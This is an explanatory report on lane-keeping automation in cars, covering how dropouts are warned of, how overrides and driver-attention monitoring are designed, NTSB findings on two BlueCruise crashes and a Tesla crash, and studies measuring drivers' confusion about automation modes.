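The system converts the distance to the next change into a time. If the automation will become unavailable in 1 km and the car is travelling at 90 km/h, the display counts down from 40 seconds. In 70 hours of driving on public roads, most initial time estimates were within 20 seconds of the actual time. The car gave its first notice to prepare for manual driving 30 seconds before the predicted end, and drivers typically switched the automation off with 20 to 25 seconds left.

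These results show that the idea can work on a familiar route. However, the seven drivers were employees of the companies involved and had been told to test the system, and no comparison group drove without the countdown. The system identified 97.5% of the stretches where the automation was unavailable, but only after the researchers had repeatedly corrected the route data, and De Campos and colleagues do not claim that it would do as well elsewhere. Stored route data can help warn drivers of a junction or a permanently unmarked stretch, but it is much less help with temporary conditions such as low sun on a wet road.

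### Early warnings and false alarms

The threshold determines how the system errs. With the conservative one, the car would warn of losing its automation in every shower. With the optimistic one, it would give no notice before a bend that it might not manage. A simple rule is to warn when the expected harm of staying silent is greater than that of a needless warning, which is when:

chance of a dropout > cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + cost of a missed warning)

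If a team considers a missed warning 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the car should warn whenever the chance of a dropout exceeds 1 in 21, or about 5%. Close to that threshold, about 20 of every 21 warnings would be needless. The rule is based on a fixed harm for each kind of error, but each false alarm makes the driver a little less likely to respond to the next warning or to keep the system on.

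The car can match the strength of its signal to the chance of a dropout. When the chance is small, it can change something on the display without a sound, as with Monsaingeon and colleagues' yellow cloud. It can reserve the tone for a dropout that is nearly certain or has already happened. The driver will miss some of the silent signals, but false ones will cause little disturbance.

### Whether more information overloads the driver

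One objection is that every added icon, cloud or countdown gives the driver another reason to look away from the road. Dönmez Özkan and colleagues found this concern throughout their review. Existing displays were often too simple to represent all the modes, but it was hard to add detail without overloading drivers, and extra sounds and vibrations could overload them too.

Their reply is that better prediction would reduce the need for detailed displays, because the system could avoid or resolve many conflicts before they reached the driver. They admit that prediction is much harder in mixed traffic than in a factory. A more practical reply for lane-keeping is that the driver does not need all four kinds of information at once. The hypothetical car from the worked example could present them like this:

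| Situation | What the driver sees | What the driver hears |
|---|---|---|
| Active, lane clear | A steering icon and "Hold the wheel" | Nothing |
| Active, one line uncertain | That line turns dotted | Nothing |
| Active, known end of steering ahead | A countdown replaces the text | One soft tone |
| Standby | "Steer" on a different background colour | A distinct tone, repeated until the driver steers |

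At any moment the driver has one icon and one short instruction to read, and a sound always means that the driver's job has changed or soon will. Nobody has tested this layout, and the repeated tone might annoy drivers on roads with patchy paint. No layout can help when the software follows the wrong line with high confidence, because the display and the steering use the same estimate of the lane.

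## Designing the override and keeping the driver able to use it

When the software follows the wrong line with high confidence, the last safeguard is a driver who notices and overrides it. The driver needs to be watching the road and to have controls that work as expected and enough time to use them.

### Four ways to override

A driver can override lane centring and adaptive cruise control by steering, braking, accelerating or pressing a button. For each action, the designer has to decide how firm it must be, whether it affects the steering, the speed control or both, and whether the system resumes by itself afterwards, though every option makes some mistake more likely.

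| Driver's action | Design choice | Mistake it invites |
|---|---|---|
| Steering | Low threshold | A nudge switches off the steering and the driver doesn't notice |
| Steering | High threshold | The driver swerves too late, or too far when the motor lets go |
| Braking | Cancels steering and speed control | The driver slows for a bend and loses the steering as it begins |
| Braking | Cancels speed control only | The driver brakes because the car is following the wrong line, and assumes the steering has stopped too |
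| Accelerating | Suspends speed control only | The driver keeps a foot on the pedal and expects the car to brake for traffic |
| Pressing a button | Same button for on and off | A driver who has lost track of the mode switches it the wrong way |
| Any of these | System resumes by itself | The driver means to keep control, and the wheel starts to move |
| Any of these | System waits for a command | The driver expects help that does not come back |

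The steering threshold is the hardest to set. In the worked example, a pull of 3 Nm put the car into standby. If the threshold were much lower, a driver who shifts their grip could switch off the automated steering by accident, which leads to mode confusion. A much higher threshold would mean that a driver swerving round a fallen load has to overcome the motor first.

Releasing the motor's torque also causes trouble. A driver who pulls with 3 Nm against a motor pushing back with 2.5 Nm turns the wheel with a net 0.5 Nm. If the motor's torque drops to zero at once, the full 3 Nm turns the wheel, and the car may lurch further than the driver intended. The designer can fade the torque out over a few tenths of a second, but the motor still pushes against the driver during that time.

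BlueCruise avoids part of the problem because drivers can make small corrections within the lane without switching it off. The NTSB calls this cooperative steering and cites work by Fuchs, Sakai and Tamura (2024) on the force at which a system yields to the driver. Lowering that force makes the car hold its lane less precisely but keeps drivers more engaged. They can feel that the system is imperfect, which discourages overreliance. The benefit is limited to systems that require hands on the wheel.

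Alarmed drivers tend to brake, so the brake pedal should always slow the car. In the worked example, braking also turns off the automatic steering, which gives drivers one simple rule. But drivers also brake gently before bends, and this would turn off the steering just before the bend. The car can soften this by sounding a tone and fading out the steering over about two seconds. Someone who brakes because the car is steering towards a barrier needs that force gone at once, so the automatic steering should cut out immediately if the driver also turns the wheel.

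Pressing the accelerator usually suspends speed control without ending it, so a driver can speed up briefly to let someone merge. In BlueCruise, it can also override automatic emergency braking, which applies the brakes when the driver doesn't respond to a hazard ahead. A driver who presses the pedal to overtake may not realise they could be overriding this protection too.

A recorded override does not prove that the driver intended it. In the Philadelphia crash described below, the car recorded an accelerator override 0.2 seconds after the impact, when the driver was very unlikely to be choosing to speed up.

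A button suits switching lane-keeping off at a planned point, such as when leaving the motorway. It is a poor emergency control because the driver has to find it first.

Whether the system should resume by itself depends on which control the driver used. It can reasonably do so after an accelerator override, because drivers feel their foot leave the pedal and know that the override is over. A steering override has no such clear end, since the hands may stay on the wheel. After braking, an automatic resumption could accelerate the car towards whatever the driver was braking for. It is safest for the speed control to resume by itself after an accelerator override, and for the driver to restart the system after steering or braking.

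### How long the driver has

Suppose a car 1.9 m wide is centred in a lane 3.5 m wide. It has (3.5 − 1.9) ÷ 2 = 0.8 m to spare on each side. The car is travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h), and the steering stops just as a bend with a radius of 800 m begins. To follow the bend, the car would need a sideways acceleration of:

speed² ÷ radius = 30² ÷ 800 = 1.125 m/s²

Without steering, the car goes straight on and the lane curves away from it at that rate. The time until the wheels reach the line is:

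time = √(2 × margin ÷ acceleration) = √(1.6 ÷ 1.125) ≈ 1.2 seconds

The result depends strongly on speed and much less on the width of the lane.

| Situation when the steering stops | Time to reach the line |
|---|---|
| 30 m/s, 800 m radius | 1.2 s |
| The same, with the car already 0.3 m towards the outside of the bend | 0.9 s |
| 20 m/s (72 km/h), 800 m radius | 1.8 s |
| 30 m/s, 2,000 m radius | 1.9 s |
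| 30 m/s, straight road, car pointing half a degree off | 3.1 s |

The driver has to act before the car reaches the line, because its sideways drift takes time to stop. In the first case, the car has moved 0.51 m after 0.95 seconds and is drifting outwards at about 1.1 m/s. If the driver then steers firmly enough to add 2 m/s² to the lateral acceleration the bend requires, the car drifts another 0.29 m before it stops moving outwards. That uses up the whole 0.8 m, so the driver has just under one second to start steering.

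On real roads, the car often takes longer than this to reach the line, because many bends tighten gradually. If the curve takes 60 m to reach its full sharpness, the time to the line rises from 1.2 to about 2.0 seconds. In a bend that starts abruptly, fading the steering out evenly over two seconds has roughly the same effect, but the software can do this only if it still has a usable estimate of the lane.

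### How quickly drivers respond

In a simulator experiment by Horrey and Wickens (2007), which the NTSB describes in its BlueCruise report, drivers responded more slowly to hazards after longer glances away from the road. They steered by hand, and occasionally a hazard appeared about 2.5 seconds ahead, just after they had looked back at the road from something inside the car. After glances of less than 1.1 seconds, they responded in 1.5 seconds on average and had no collisions. After glances of more than 1.6 seconds, they took 2 seconds and collided more often.

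These times start when the driver looks up. If the steering stops halfway through a 1.6-second glance away from the road, another 0.8 seconds pass before the driver looks up. The table applies the response times to the bend above.

| Driver | Time before steering | Where the car is by then |
|---|---|---|
| Back from a short glance | 1.5 s | 0.5 m over the line |
| Back from a long glance | 2.0 s | 1.5 m over the line |
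| Halfway through a 1.6-second glance | 2.8 s | 3.6 m over the line |

In the last row, the car has crossed more than the width of the next lane. Even the quickest driver reacts too late to stay inside the line, although crossing it by half a metre on an empty road is often survivable.

The comparison is rough because responding to a sudden hazard is a different task from noticing that the steering has stopped, and neither group had been watching the road continuously. A driver who has been watching can see the bend coming, and one who is also holding the wheel may feel it go slack. In Flemisch and colleagues' test of a silent failure before a bend, only the drivers who had been sharing control stayed in their lane. However, partial automation gives drivers less to do than the manual driving Horrey and Wickens tested, so they may look away for longer.

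The participants in Monsaingeon and colleagues' simulator study, who knew they were in an experiment, ended up on average between 0.64 and 1.12 m from the lane centre after the automated steering stopped in a sharp bend. With a margin of 0.8 m, many would have touched the line.

A design team therefore cannot rely on the override alone when the automatic steering may stop in a bend. A driver halfway through a glance would need a warning nearly two seconds before the steering stops. That figure is based on average response times, so many drivers would need longer. If the car cannot predict the loss of automatic steering that early, it has to slow down before bends or keep to roads where such losses are rare.

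### Monitoring the driver

Driver monitoring is meant to keep the driver ready to use the override. The older method, measuring steering force, is cheap, but it doesn't detect where the driver is looking, and some drivers hang a weight on the wheel to imitate a hand. Before a fatal crash in Williston, Florida, which the NTSB investigated in 2017, Tesla's Autopilot had steered for 37 minutes of the trip and detected force from the driver for a total of 25 seconds.

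A camera facing the driver gives more direct evidence of attention. In the 2022 Mustang Mach-E, the camera sits on the steering column and estimates where the driver is looking from the position of the eyes and head. Ford divided the driver's surroundings into zones, such as the windscreen, the side windows, the instrument panel, the central screen and the footwells. The system counts the driver as attentive only when they look towards the windscreen. If they keep looking elsewhere, the alerts escalate.

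| Time looking away | What the car does |
|---|---|
| 5 seconds | Shows a message, and sounds a chime unless the driver is looking at the instrument panel |
| 8 seconds | Adds the chime for a driver who is still looking at the instrument panel |
| Longer | Sounds a continuous alert and adds one the driver can feel |
| Still no response | Brakes to 10 km/h, or to a stop if it cannot see the lane lines |

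At 30 m/s, the car travels 150 m in the five seconds before the first alert. In the example, the car leaves its lane in a quarter of that time, so the alert comes too late to help a driver who is looking away when the steering stops. The alert helps by discouraging long glances away from the road.

The last step is itself dangerous, because a car stopped in a live motorway lane is the kind of hazard that both BlueCruise drivers hit. Stopping may still be the best option when nobody responds, since the alternative is to keep going at full speed, but the danger is a reason to recover the driver's attention well before that point.

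The camera can't tell whether a driver who faces the road is paying attention, and Ford did not design it to detect drowsiness or drunkenness. A separate Ford feature monitors steering for signs of drowsiness, so it works only while the driver is steering by hand.

The condition for resetting the timer matters as much as its length. In the Mach-E, one forward glance of 0.2 seconds was normally enough to restart the five-second timer. A driver could look away for 4.8 seconds, look at the road for 0.2 seconds, and repeat this indefinitely without an alert, keeping their eyes off the road 96% of the time.

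The European New Car Assessment Programme (Euro NCAP), which publishes safety ratings, asks for more. For a top rating, a car must warn the driver after 3 seconds of looking away, and also when separate glances add up to 10 seconds within any 30-second period. The driver has to look ahead for 2 seconds to reset the count. A driver who kept each glance just under 3 seconds and looked up only briefly would get a warning after about 11 seconds. Even under this stricter rule, if a 2-second look clears the whole count, a determined driver could spend nearly 80% of the time looking away without a warning.

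### San Antonio

On 24 February 2024, at 9:48 pm, a Mustang Mach-E in hands-free mode hit a Honda CR-V stopped in the centre lane of Interstate 10 in San Antonio, Texas. The Mustang was travelling at 74.7 mph (120 km/h), about 5 mph over the limit. The Honda's driver died. His blood alcohol was about four times the Texas standard for presuming a driver impaired, but investigators could not establish why he had stopped.

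The road was straight and lit, and the Honda had been in view for about 12 seconds. Another driver had already changed lanes to avoid it. Neither the Ford nor its driver braked or steered.

The monitoring data cover the last five seconds. The driver, who was following directions to a charging station, looked at the central screen three times, for 1.4, 1.6 and 1.0 seconds. After each of these glances he looked at the road, for 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds. His glances at the road add up to 1 second, the figure the NTSB's investigators use in their analysis. One passage of their report gives the total as at most 0.4 seconds, but that was the length of his longest single glance at the road.

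The system classed him as attentive throughout, with medium to high confidence. Every glance at the road had reset the timer. None of his glances at the screen exceeded the 2-second maximum that the US road safety regulator recommends for in-car devices, but the overall pattern of glances left him almost no chance of seeing the Honda.

Laboratory studies cited by the NTSB suggest why such short looks fail. People can spot an obvious hazard in less than half a second of video when half of the scenes contain one. When only 1% of the scenes contained one, viewers of brief clips missed 57% of the hazards. Hazards are also rare for a driver on a quiet motorway at night, who doesn't expect a stationary car.

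The system had warned him twice, 29 and 8 seconds before the crash, each time after he had looked away for at least five seconds. He must have looked up each time, because the alerts did not escalate. The NTSB estimates that he looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds. That is slightly too high, because most of the first long glance came before that period, and the documented glances within it total about 10 to 13 seconds. Even that total would reach Euro NCAP's limit, so a car built to that standard would probably have warned him again, unless he had looked ahead for two full seconds between glances.

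### Philadelphia

Eight days later, at 3:16 am on 3 March, another Mach-E in hands-free mode hit two stationary cars on Interstate 95 in Philadelphia. One had broken down, and the driver of the other had apparently stopped to help. Both of those drivers died. The Mach-E was travelling at 72 mph (116 km/h) through roadworks with a limit of 45 mph (72 km/h).

The NTSB estimated the Ford driver's blood alcohol at the time of the crash at 0.14 to 0.19 g/dL, about twice the state's standard of 0.08, based on a hospital test taken three and a half hours later. A blood sample also contained the main psychoactive compound in cannabis, which may have added to her impairment, although nobody recorded when the sample was taken.

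She was probably using her phone as well. The monitoring system recorded her looking through the windscreen for all of the last five seconds and classed her as attentive with high confidence. But a picture from its camera shows her holding a dark rectangular object at the top of the steering wheel. Investigators put another driver in the same position in a similar car and had him look at a phone held there. The system classed his gaze as "Front Windshield" every time, because the camera on the steering column could not see what lay between the top of the wheel and the road.

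Her speed shortened the time she had to react. The stationary cars would have been visible from at least 160 m, a distance covered in about 5 seconds at 71 mph and 7.9 seconds at 45 mph. A car ahead of her swerved round them and may have hidden them for part of that time. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver at the speed limit could probably have started to avoid them.

The car's sensors first registered a stationary vehicle in the lane 0.4 seconds before the impact, with a confidence of 0 on a scale from 0 to 5, and emergency braking required a 5. The NTSB found that at 45 mph, the car would have been more likely to warn the driver sooner or to reduce the force of the crash.

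### Overreliance with the mode correctly understood

In both cases, the NTSB included overreliance on the automation in the probable cause but did not cite mode confusion. The San Antonio driver correctly told police that BlueCruise was engaged. The Philadelphia driver said that her car was in "auto drive" mode, which was imprecise but not obviously wrong. Both drivers apparently knew that the car was steering and trusted it to drive safely while they looked at something else.

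These statements came after a crash, and the investigators never interviewed either driver themselves. They judged that the San Antonio driver understood the system, partly because he had driven the car for more than 11,000 miles, but they could not determine how well the Philadelphia driver knew the system.

Some of the overreliance may also have involved mode confusion, because Ford's cruise control changes its behavior at 65 mph without alerting the driver. A driver who had often felt the car brake for stopped traffic in town might expect it to do the same at 75 mph. The evidence doesn't show whether either driver had thought about this.

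Better monitoring and a lower speed might have helped a driver who already knew which mode the car was in but wasn't looking at the road. A brighter icon or a clearer word for hands-free mode would not have helped.

### What the NTSB asked Ford to change

The NTSB made two recommendations to Ford, both for new vehicles, and others to government. The first is to improve the driver monitoring so that it warns when short glances away from the road add up, distinguishes looking at the road from looking at a phone in front of it, and times its alerts to minimize how long the driver looks away. The second is to make BlueCruise work only when automatic emergency braking is on, and to make its speed assistance limit excessive speeding.

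| Recommended change | San Antonio | Philadelphia |
|---|---|---|
| Count repeated short glances | Would probably have produced another warning | Little effect, since the system recorded her eyes as on the road |
| Detect a phone in the line of sight | No effect | Could have produced a warning |
| Require emergency braking to be on | No effect: it was on | No effect: it was on |
| Limit speeding | Little effect at 5 mph over | Would have given her more time |

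The speed recommendation will work only if drivers cannot set the system far above the posted limit. Ford's speed assistance adjusts the cruise speed to the posted limit, but drivers can set it to allow up to 20 mph more. In the Philadelphia roadworks, the maximum setting would have allowed 65 mph. The Ford was going faster than that, so the NTSB inferred that the driver had not switched the function on.

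Another warning might not have helped the San Antonio driver, who had already received two and looked back at the screen after each. A warning draws a driver's eyes to the road for a moment, but a driver who trusts the car has little reason to keep them there. After repeated alerts, a car could respond more firmly, for example by ending hands-free mode for the rest of the trip.

Ford's answers to the investigators mostly explain why the cars did not brake. Ford said it would not expect emergency braking with current radar and cameras to recognise a stationary car at high speed at night with enough confidence to act. It also believes it weighs the risk of false alarms as the rest of the industry does. This is a reasonable account of the sensors' limits, but it strengthens the case for better driver monitoring, because only the driver is left to notice the stopped car.

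The NTSB also gave Ford some credit. BlueCruise tracks the driver's gaze and restricts hands-free mode to mapped motorways, as the agency had earlier urged other carmakers to do. Two independent testing organisations had rated the system favourably against its rivals.

### The Texas crash

Both BlueCruise drivers failed to override the system when an override was needed. In Texas in June 2026, a car crashed after its driver overrode its automated system.

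According to the NTSB's preliminary report, *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), the driver of a Tesla Model 3 in Katy, near Houston, had engaged Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which is a Level 2 system despite its name. Data from the car indicate that he then overrode it by pressing the accelerator to 100%. The street ended at a junction where traffic has to turn right. The car went straight on and hit a house at more than 70 mph (113 km/h) in a 30 mph zone, killing a woman inside.

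Tesla had given a similar account four days after the crash. The local news site Covering Katy also reports Tesla's statement that the driver held the pedal down until the collision, in *NTSB Confirms Tesla Driver Overrode Full Self-Driving Before Fatal Katy-Area Crash*. The driver faces a manslaughter charge.

The preliminary report, published on 15 July, does not determine the cause or explain why the driver pressed the pedal. He could have meant to accelerate, mistaken it for the brake, or lost control of his foot, and the pedal data would look much the same in each case.

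Fortune (2026) reported that the driver had told police the self-driving software was on. That does not necessarily contradict the NTSB's finding that he had engaged the software before overriding it. "On" is ambiguous during an override, when the system may still be steering but no longer controls the speed. A display should therefore show the override as a separate state, with a message such as "You control the speed".

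### Whether the driver should always win

After a crash like the one in Texas, people may conclude that the car should have refused the driver's command. A system that knows the speed limit and the street layout could ignore a fully pressed accelerator. The same reasoning would let it resist a swerve or a lane change, as Nguyen and colleagues' controller does when it classifies the driver as distracted.

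The two BlueCruise crashes are good evidence against giving the car the authority to reject unsafe steering. In Philadelphia, the sensors showed no vehicle in the lane for more than a second before the impact and detected the stationary car only in the last 0.4 seconds. If the driver had looked up and swerved a second before the crash, a system with that authority might well have blocked the swerve, because its sensors showed an empty lane ahead and the driver was suddenly steering towards the next one.

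Driver monitoring is no better as a basis for deciding whether the driver or the car should have control. It classed both drivers as attentive when neither was paying attention to the road, so a rule that lets the car overrule only distracted drivers would not have applied to them. If monitoring made the opposite error, the same rule would let the car overrule drivers who were watching the road.

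A guaranteed override is also easier to learn than one that depends on how the car has classified the driver. It suits Level 2 automation, where the driver is responsible for the result.

These arguments are weaker for the accelerator. Drivers correct most of a lane-keeping system's errors by steering or slowing down, and seldom by accelerating hard. The harm from a mistake also grows quickly with speed, since a car has more than five times as much kinetic energy at 70 mph as at 30 mph. If the system wrongly blocks the driver's attempt to accelerate, the car usually just stays slow, whereas wrongly blocking the steering may cause a collision.

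A driver sometimes needs to accelerate, for example to clear a level crossing or get out of the way of a lorry. One compromise is to make the pedal harder to press above the speed limit, as some speed assistance systems do. A driver who has confused the pedals might then notice the mistake, but the extra resistance would do little to stop someone pushing with full force. Other systems limit the speed electronically, which would stop both of these drivers but also one who needs to accelerate.

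The car can also act when the driver does nothing. If the driver has not touched a pedal or the wheel, emergency braking for a stopped vehicle does not overrule them. The NTSB's recommendations to Ford restrict settings that the driver chooses in advance, when there is time to understand a refusal, such as switching off emergency braking or allowing the car to go 20 mph over the speed limit. They do not reduce the driver's authority in the moment.

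| What the driver does | Suggested rule |
|---|---|
| Brakes | The car always slows down |
| Steers | The driver always wins, at the same moderate force every time |
| Accelerates moderately | The driver wins, and the display shows who controls the speed |
| Accelerates far beyond the speed limit | The pedal resists, and the car limits the speed unless the driver releases the pedal and presses it again |
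| Does nothing | The car may warn, brake and finally stop |

The fourth rule is the most doubtful, and nobody has tested it in this form. A driver who panics may pump the pedal and lift the limit by accident. The car may also have the wrong speed limit. The map in the Philadelphia car gave 55 mph for a stretch where the posted limit was 45, and an error in the other direction could hold back a driver joining a fast motorway. One crash whose cause is undetermined is not enough to show how often such a limit would save a life or hinder the driver.

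## Testing drivers for mode confusion

A design team can check the system's modes, display and override on paper, but only by making assumptions about the driver. To learn what real drivers believe, the team has to test them in the car. Confused drivers don't know they are confused, so they can't report it, and the team has to infer the confusion from what they say and do.

Plum and Shi (2025) write in *Raising Awareness for Confusion* that they know of no standard measure of mode awareness for driving modes. Some researchers define mode awareness as knowing only which mode is active, while others include knowledge of every mode the car offers. A test needs separate questions for these two kinds of knowledge, because a driver may know what standby means and still not notice that the car is in it.

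### Five measures and what they miss

| Measure | What the team does | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Question during the drive | Asks which mode the car is in, or who is steering | Confusion that the question itself clears up |
| Questionnaire | Asks afterwards how the modes work and how clear the display was | Brief confusion that the driver never noticed |
| Gaze | Records when the driver looks at the road and the display | Whether the driver understood what they saw |
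| Actions | Looks for actions that fit the wrong mode | Why the driver acted that way |
| Thinking aloud | Has the driver describe their thoughts while driving | Anything the driver takes for granted and doesn't mention |

The most direct way to measure which mode drivers believe the system is in is to ask them during the drive. De Goede, Cleij and colleagues (2025) developed such a test in *Who is driving*, a SWOV study. They collected likely causes of confusion from the manuals and owners' forums of two production cars and recreated them in a virtual-reality simulator. They then froze the scene at chosen moments and asked participants which mode they thought the system was in.

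Van der Ploeg, Subraveti and colleagues (2025) reported promising results in *Application of SOTIF for the assessment of HMIs*, a report from the Dutch research organisation TNO. But interruptions can change how people behave, and a driver who has answered one question about the mode will probably watch it more closely afterwards, so the first answer is the most useful. The team can't freeze anything on a real road, so it should also record whether the driver glanced at the display before answering.

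If drivers who have lost track of the mode guess at random among three modes, a third of them will be right. Six wrong answers from 60 drivers would then suggest that about nine did not know the mode. Asking drivers how sure they are also helps, because a driver who says "standby, I think" is in less danger than one who is certain and wrong.

Questionnaires are inexpensive, but they often measure something slightly different from mode confusion. TNO's *Development of a measurement scale to assess Automated Driving System HMIs* describes nine items on whether users find the information from an automated system clear and unambiguous. A driver can find a display clear and still misread it. The 2025 TNO report lists a "Mode Confusion Questionnaire" among its abbreviations but gives no results from one.

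Gaze data can rule out some explanations, since a driver who never looked at the display cannot have learned of a mode change from its icon. But a gaze towards the road is weak evidence of what the driver has taken in. In both BlueCruise crashes, the monitoring system classed an inattentive driver as attentive. Researchers have also tried measuring heart rate, sweating and performance on a second task. These respond to stress and workload in general, and a driver who is calmly certain of the wrong mode may show no sign of either.

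### Why a wrong action is weak evidence

Plum and Shi are mainly concerned with studies that infer mode confusion from behaviour. In their example, a driver using a hands-required Level 2 system picks up a phone and answers a message. The driver may think the car is in a Level 3 mode, in which texting would be acceptable, or may know the mode and its demands and text anyway. A camera would record the same behaviour in both cases.

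Correct behaviour is also ambiguous, because a confused driver may hold the wheel out of habit or in response to a prompt. Plum and Shi draw these possibilities as a tree and suggest that each branch has its own probability, though they have no data on those probabilities.

Suppose that 10 of 100 drivers in hands-required mode wrongly think they are in hands-free mode, and 8 of those 10 let go of the wheel. Of the other 90, who know the correct mode, 18 also let go.

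| | Lets go | Holds the wheel | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confused about the mode | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Knows the mode | 18 | 72 | 90 |
| Total | 26 | 74 | 100 |

A team that counted every driver who let go of the wheel as confused would report a confusion rate of 26%, when the true rate is 10%. Only 8 of the 26 drivers who let go (31%) were confused.

Plum and Shi recommend combining measures, and the same example shows why. Suppose the team also asks drivers which mode is active, and 90% of confused drivers and 5% of the others answer wrongly. Among the 26 who let go, about 7 confused drivers and 1 aware driver would give a wrong answer. A driver who both lets go and names the wrong mode is therefore confused in nearly nine cases out of ten. However, this stricter test misses about 3 of the 10 confused drivers. The calculation also assumes that the two measures err independently, which a team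 would need to check.

### Two on-road studies

In 2020, Wilson and colleagues published an influential on-road study of partial automation in a Tesla Model S. According to van der Ploeg and colleagues, several participants believed that the car was steering and controlling its speed when it was only controlling its speed, or doing neither. They often found out because a researcher prompted them or the car did something unexpected. One driver noticed that he had to steer, and only then saw that the large blue icon was missing from the dashboard.

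*Is conditionally automated driving a bad idea?* (Kim, Novakazi and Karlsson, 2025) reports that drivers failed to notice an unintended deactivation even though the researchers had added a sound to the visual signals. None of the confusions led to a dangerous situation. Some of these drivers might have stayed mistaken if nobody had asked them, and that lesson for testing still applies, although the study is old and the cars' displays have since changed.

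Kim and colleagues, from Delft and Chalmers universities, studied what happens when one car offers both Level 2 and Level 3. In September 2022, sixteen drivers took a modified Volvo XC90 along a highway in Gothenburg for about 45 minutes. All of them regularly drove cars with adaptive cruise control. They could use a hands-required Level 2 system whenever they wanted. On some stretches the car also offered Level 3, which a driver hidden in the back seat simulated by taking over the controls, a method known as Wizard-of-Oz. The participants thought aloud while two cameras recorded them, and were then interviewed for about half an hour.

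| What the researchers observed | Times | Drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Switched Level 2 off by accident | 6 | 3 |
| Tried to start Level 3 where it was unavailable | 19 | 15 in the paper's table, 4 in its text |
| Took hands off the wheel in Level 2 | 11 | 5 |
| Kept hands on the wheel in Level 3 | 12 | 3 |
| Unsure of the mode after Level 3 ended | 3 | 3 |

The last row is the clearest evidence of lost mode awareness, because the drivers reported it themselves. One described being "not exactly clear on what kind of mode I was in". Two of the three expected the car to return to Level 2, which they had been using before, but it returned to manual driving. All three cases occurred at a driver's first takeover.

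The hands-off cases are harder to interpret. In two of the eleven, the driver's hands hovered near the wheel, as if to test the system, and in the other nine the driver let go completely. Kim and colleagues suggest that the drivers may have not understood the instructions, wanted to see what the system could do, thought they were in Level 3, or carried over a habit from it. Keeping hands on the wheel in Level 3 is not a mistake, since the system allows it, and a wary driver might well do so.

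Five of 16 drivers is 31%, but with so few drivers the 95% confidence interval runs from about 11% to 59%. The study is much better evidence of what kinds of mistake occur than of how common they are.

Each participant used two displays. Drivers let go of the wheel in Level 2 four times with a display that showed a large picture of a hand on the wheel, and seven times with one that used a small icon. The size of the picture may explain the difference, though the numbers are small. A related paper, *Mind Over Matter* (Novakazi, Kim and Karlsson, 2025), reports that errors occurred with every display and that drivers' existing beliefs about the automation were a major cause. A team that tests only its display could therefore miss much of the problem.

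### TNO's tests with a BMW

Van der Ploeg and colleagues tried an approach that takes fewer resources and that an approval authority could use on a finished car. They first read the owner's manual and drew a diagram of every mode and transition. For transitions that looked risky, they listed each signal between car and driver and asked whether the receiver could miss or misinterpret it. They then checked their analysis by driving the car, a BMW 740d with systems from Level 0 to Level 3, on roads around Düsseldorf.

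The manual was misleading about the hands-free Level 2 mode, which the researchers had understood would start automatically once conditions were right. In the car, the display showed that the mode was "ready", but it started only when the driver let go of the wheel. Drivers also saw a message that they could keep their hands in a comfortable position near the wheel, but it did not state directly that they could let go. The testers at first wondered why the mode would not start.

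A more serious problem appeared in the Level 3 mode, which works only in slow traffic. Seconds after a test driver switched it on, the queue ahead sped up and the car issued a takeover request. The driver pressed the accelerator to the floor, but the car did not respond because the driver's hands were touching the wheel too lightly. The United Nations regulation for these systems allows the accelerator to end automated driving only if the driver is also holding the wheel. Van der Ploeg and colleagues suggest that the car could at least have prompted the driver to grip the wheel.

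The driver responded at once but was wrong about what the takeover required. A team that measured only reaction time would have counted this as a good takeover. The mistake arose from an ordinary, unplanned change in traffic, which is a good reason to do some testing outside the simulator.

The report does not give the number of drivers, and the drivers were experts who had drawn a diagram of the modes, which makes them unlike ordinary buyers. Their results show that a confusion is possible, so the method is suited to finding situations to include in a larger test with drivers.

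### Testing a function that is not yet on sale

Carmakers need to test drivers early, while they can still change the design, but the new function may not yet be safe enough for traffic. A trained person can simulate the function instead. *Evaluation of simulated Level 2 hands-free driving in real traffic*, by Witt, Raisch and colleagues, describes how BMW does this.

The researchers used a production car with hands-required lane centring. When the participant pressed a button to start the simulated hands-free mode, the researchers' equipment switched off the sensor that detects hands on the wheel, and the display showed the new mode. A safety driver in the passenger seat had a second set of pedals, extra mirrors and hidden functions on a row of switches. With these, the safety driver could make the mode available or unavailable, issue warnings, and make the car drift out of its lane. BMW's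 instructors had trained the safety drivers to control the car from that seat.

Twenty people drove the car near Phoenix, Arizona, and the researchers analysed the 18 for whom they had video. Each experienced two drifts towards the hard shoulder, first with an urgent warning and later without one. The safety driver triggered the drifts only at chosen places, when no other vehicle was close by and the participant was paying attention.

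Every driver steered back, taking between 0.42 and 1.44 seconds to respond. They were faster with the warning, but the drift with a warning always came first, so practice or tiredness may also have affected the comparison. Several drivers crossed the line with one wheel. The safety driver never had to act first but sometimes steadied the car afterwards. In the earlier calculation for a bend, a driver has just under one second to start steering, so the slowest of these attentive drivers would have been too late.

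The interviews afterwards are more revealing for mode confusion.

| Belief about the hands-free mode | New users (11) | Frequent users of partial automation (7) |
|---|---|---|
| The system is responsible for driving | 7 | 1 |
| The driver need not monitor all the time | 2 | 2 |
| The system always gives an early warning | 3 | 1 |

Eight of the 18 drivers held the system responsible, but all eight had grabbed the wheel promptly, so they would have passed a test based on behaviour alone. They were wrong about what hands-free mode required of them, but they may have known it was on, so this is not quite confusion about the active mode. On a longer, duller drive, their mistaken belief might lead them to stop watching.

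Witt and colleagues suggest that experience corrects such beliefs. This is plausible, but if experience made no difference, a gap as large as 7 of 11 against 1 of 7 would occur by chance about 7% of the time. Frequent users may also understand the system better because people who understand it are more likely to keep using it.

### Ford's research before BlueCruise

Ford ran larger studies while developing BlueCruise and later gave the documents to the US road safety regulator. The Wall Street Journal's *Hands-Free Driving Systems Confuse Drivers, but Carmakers Push for More* describes what reporters found in the unredacted versions.

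In 2018, Ford had more than 40 people drive a Cadillac with Super Cruise, General Motors' hands-free system, on a highway in Michigan. One in four wrongly believed that the system would bring the car back if its steering failed and the car left the lane. Four in five missed the first warning to take over, a flashing green light, although they noticed later ones.

In 2019, Ford tested its own system on Highway 101 in California. More than half of the drivers failed to press the correct button for adaptive cruise control, and 60% believed that the car would steer itself back into its lane. When Ford simulated an event that required drivers to take over, 10% did not respond to the first warnings.

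Ford replied that it had improved the graphics and messages before launching BlueCruise in 2021. It said that nearly all participants in its pre-launch tests understood the critical parts of the system after a single drive, and that customer feedback and company research since the launch showed no sign of confusion. General Motors said that the 2018 results do not reflect its current system or how familiar customers now are with it.

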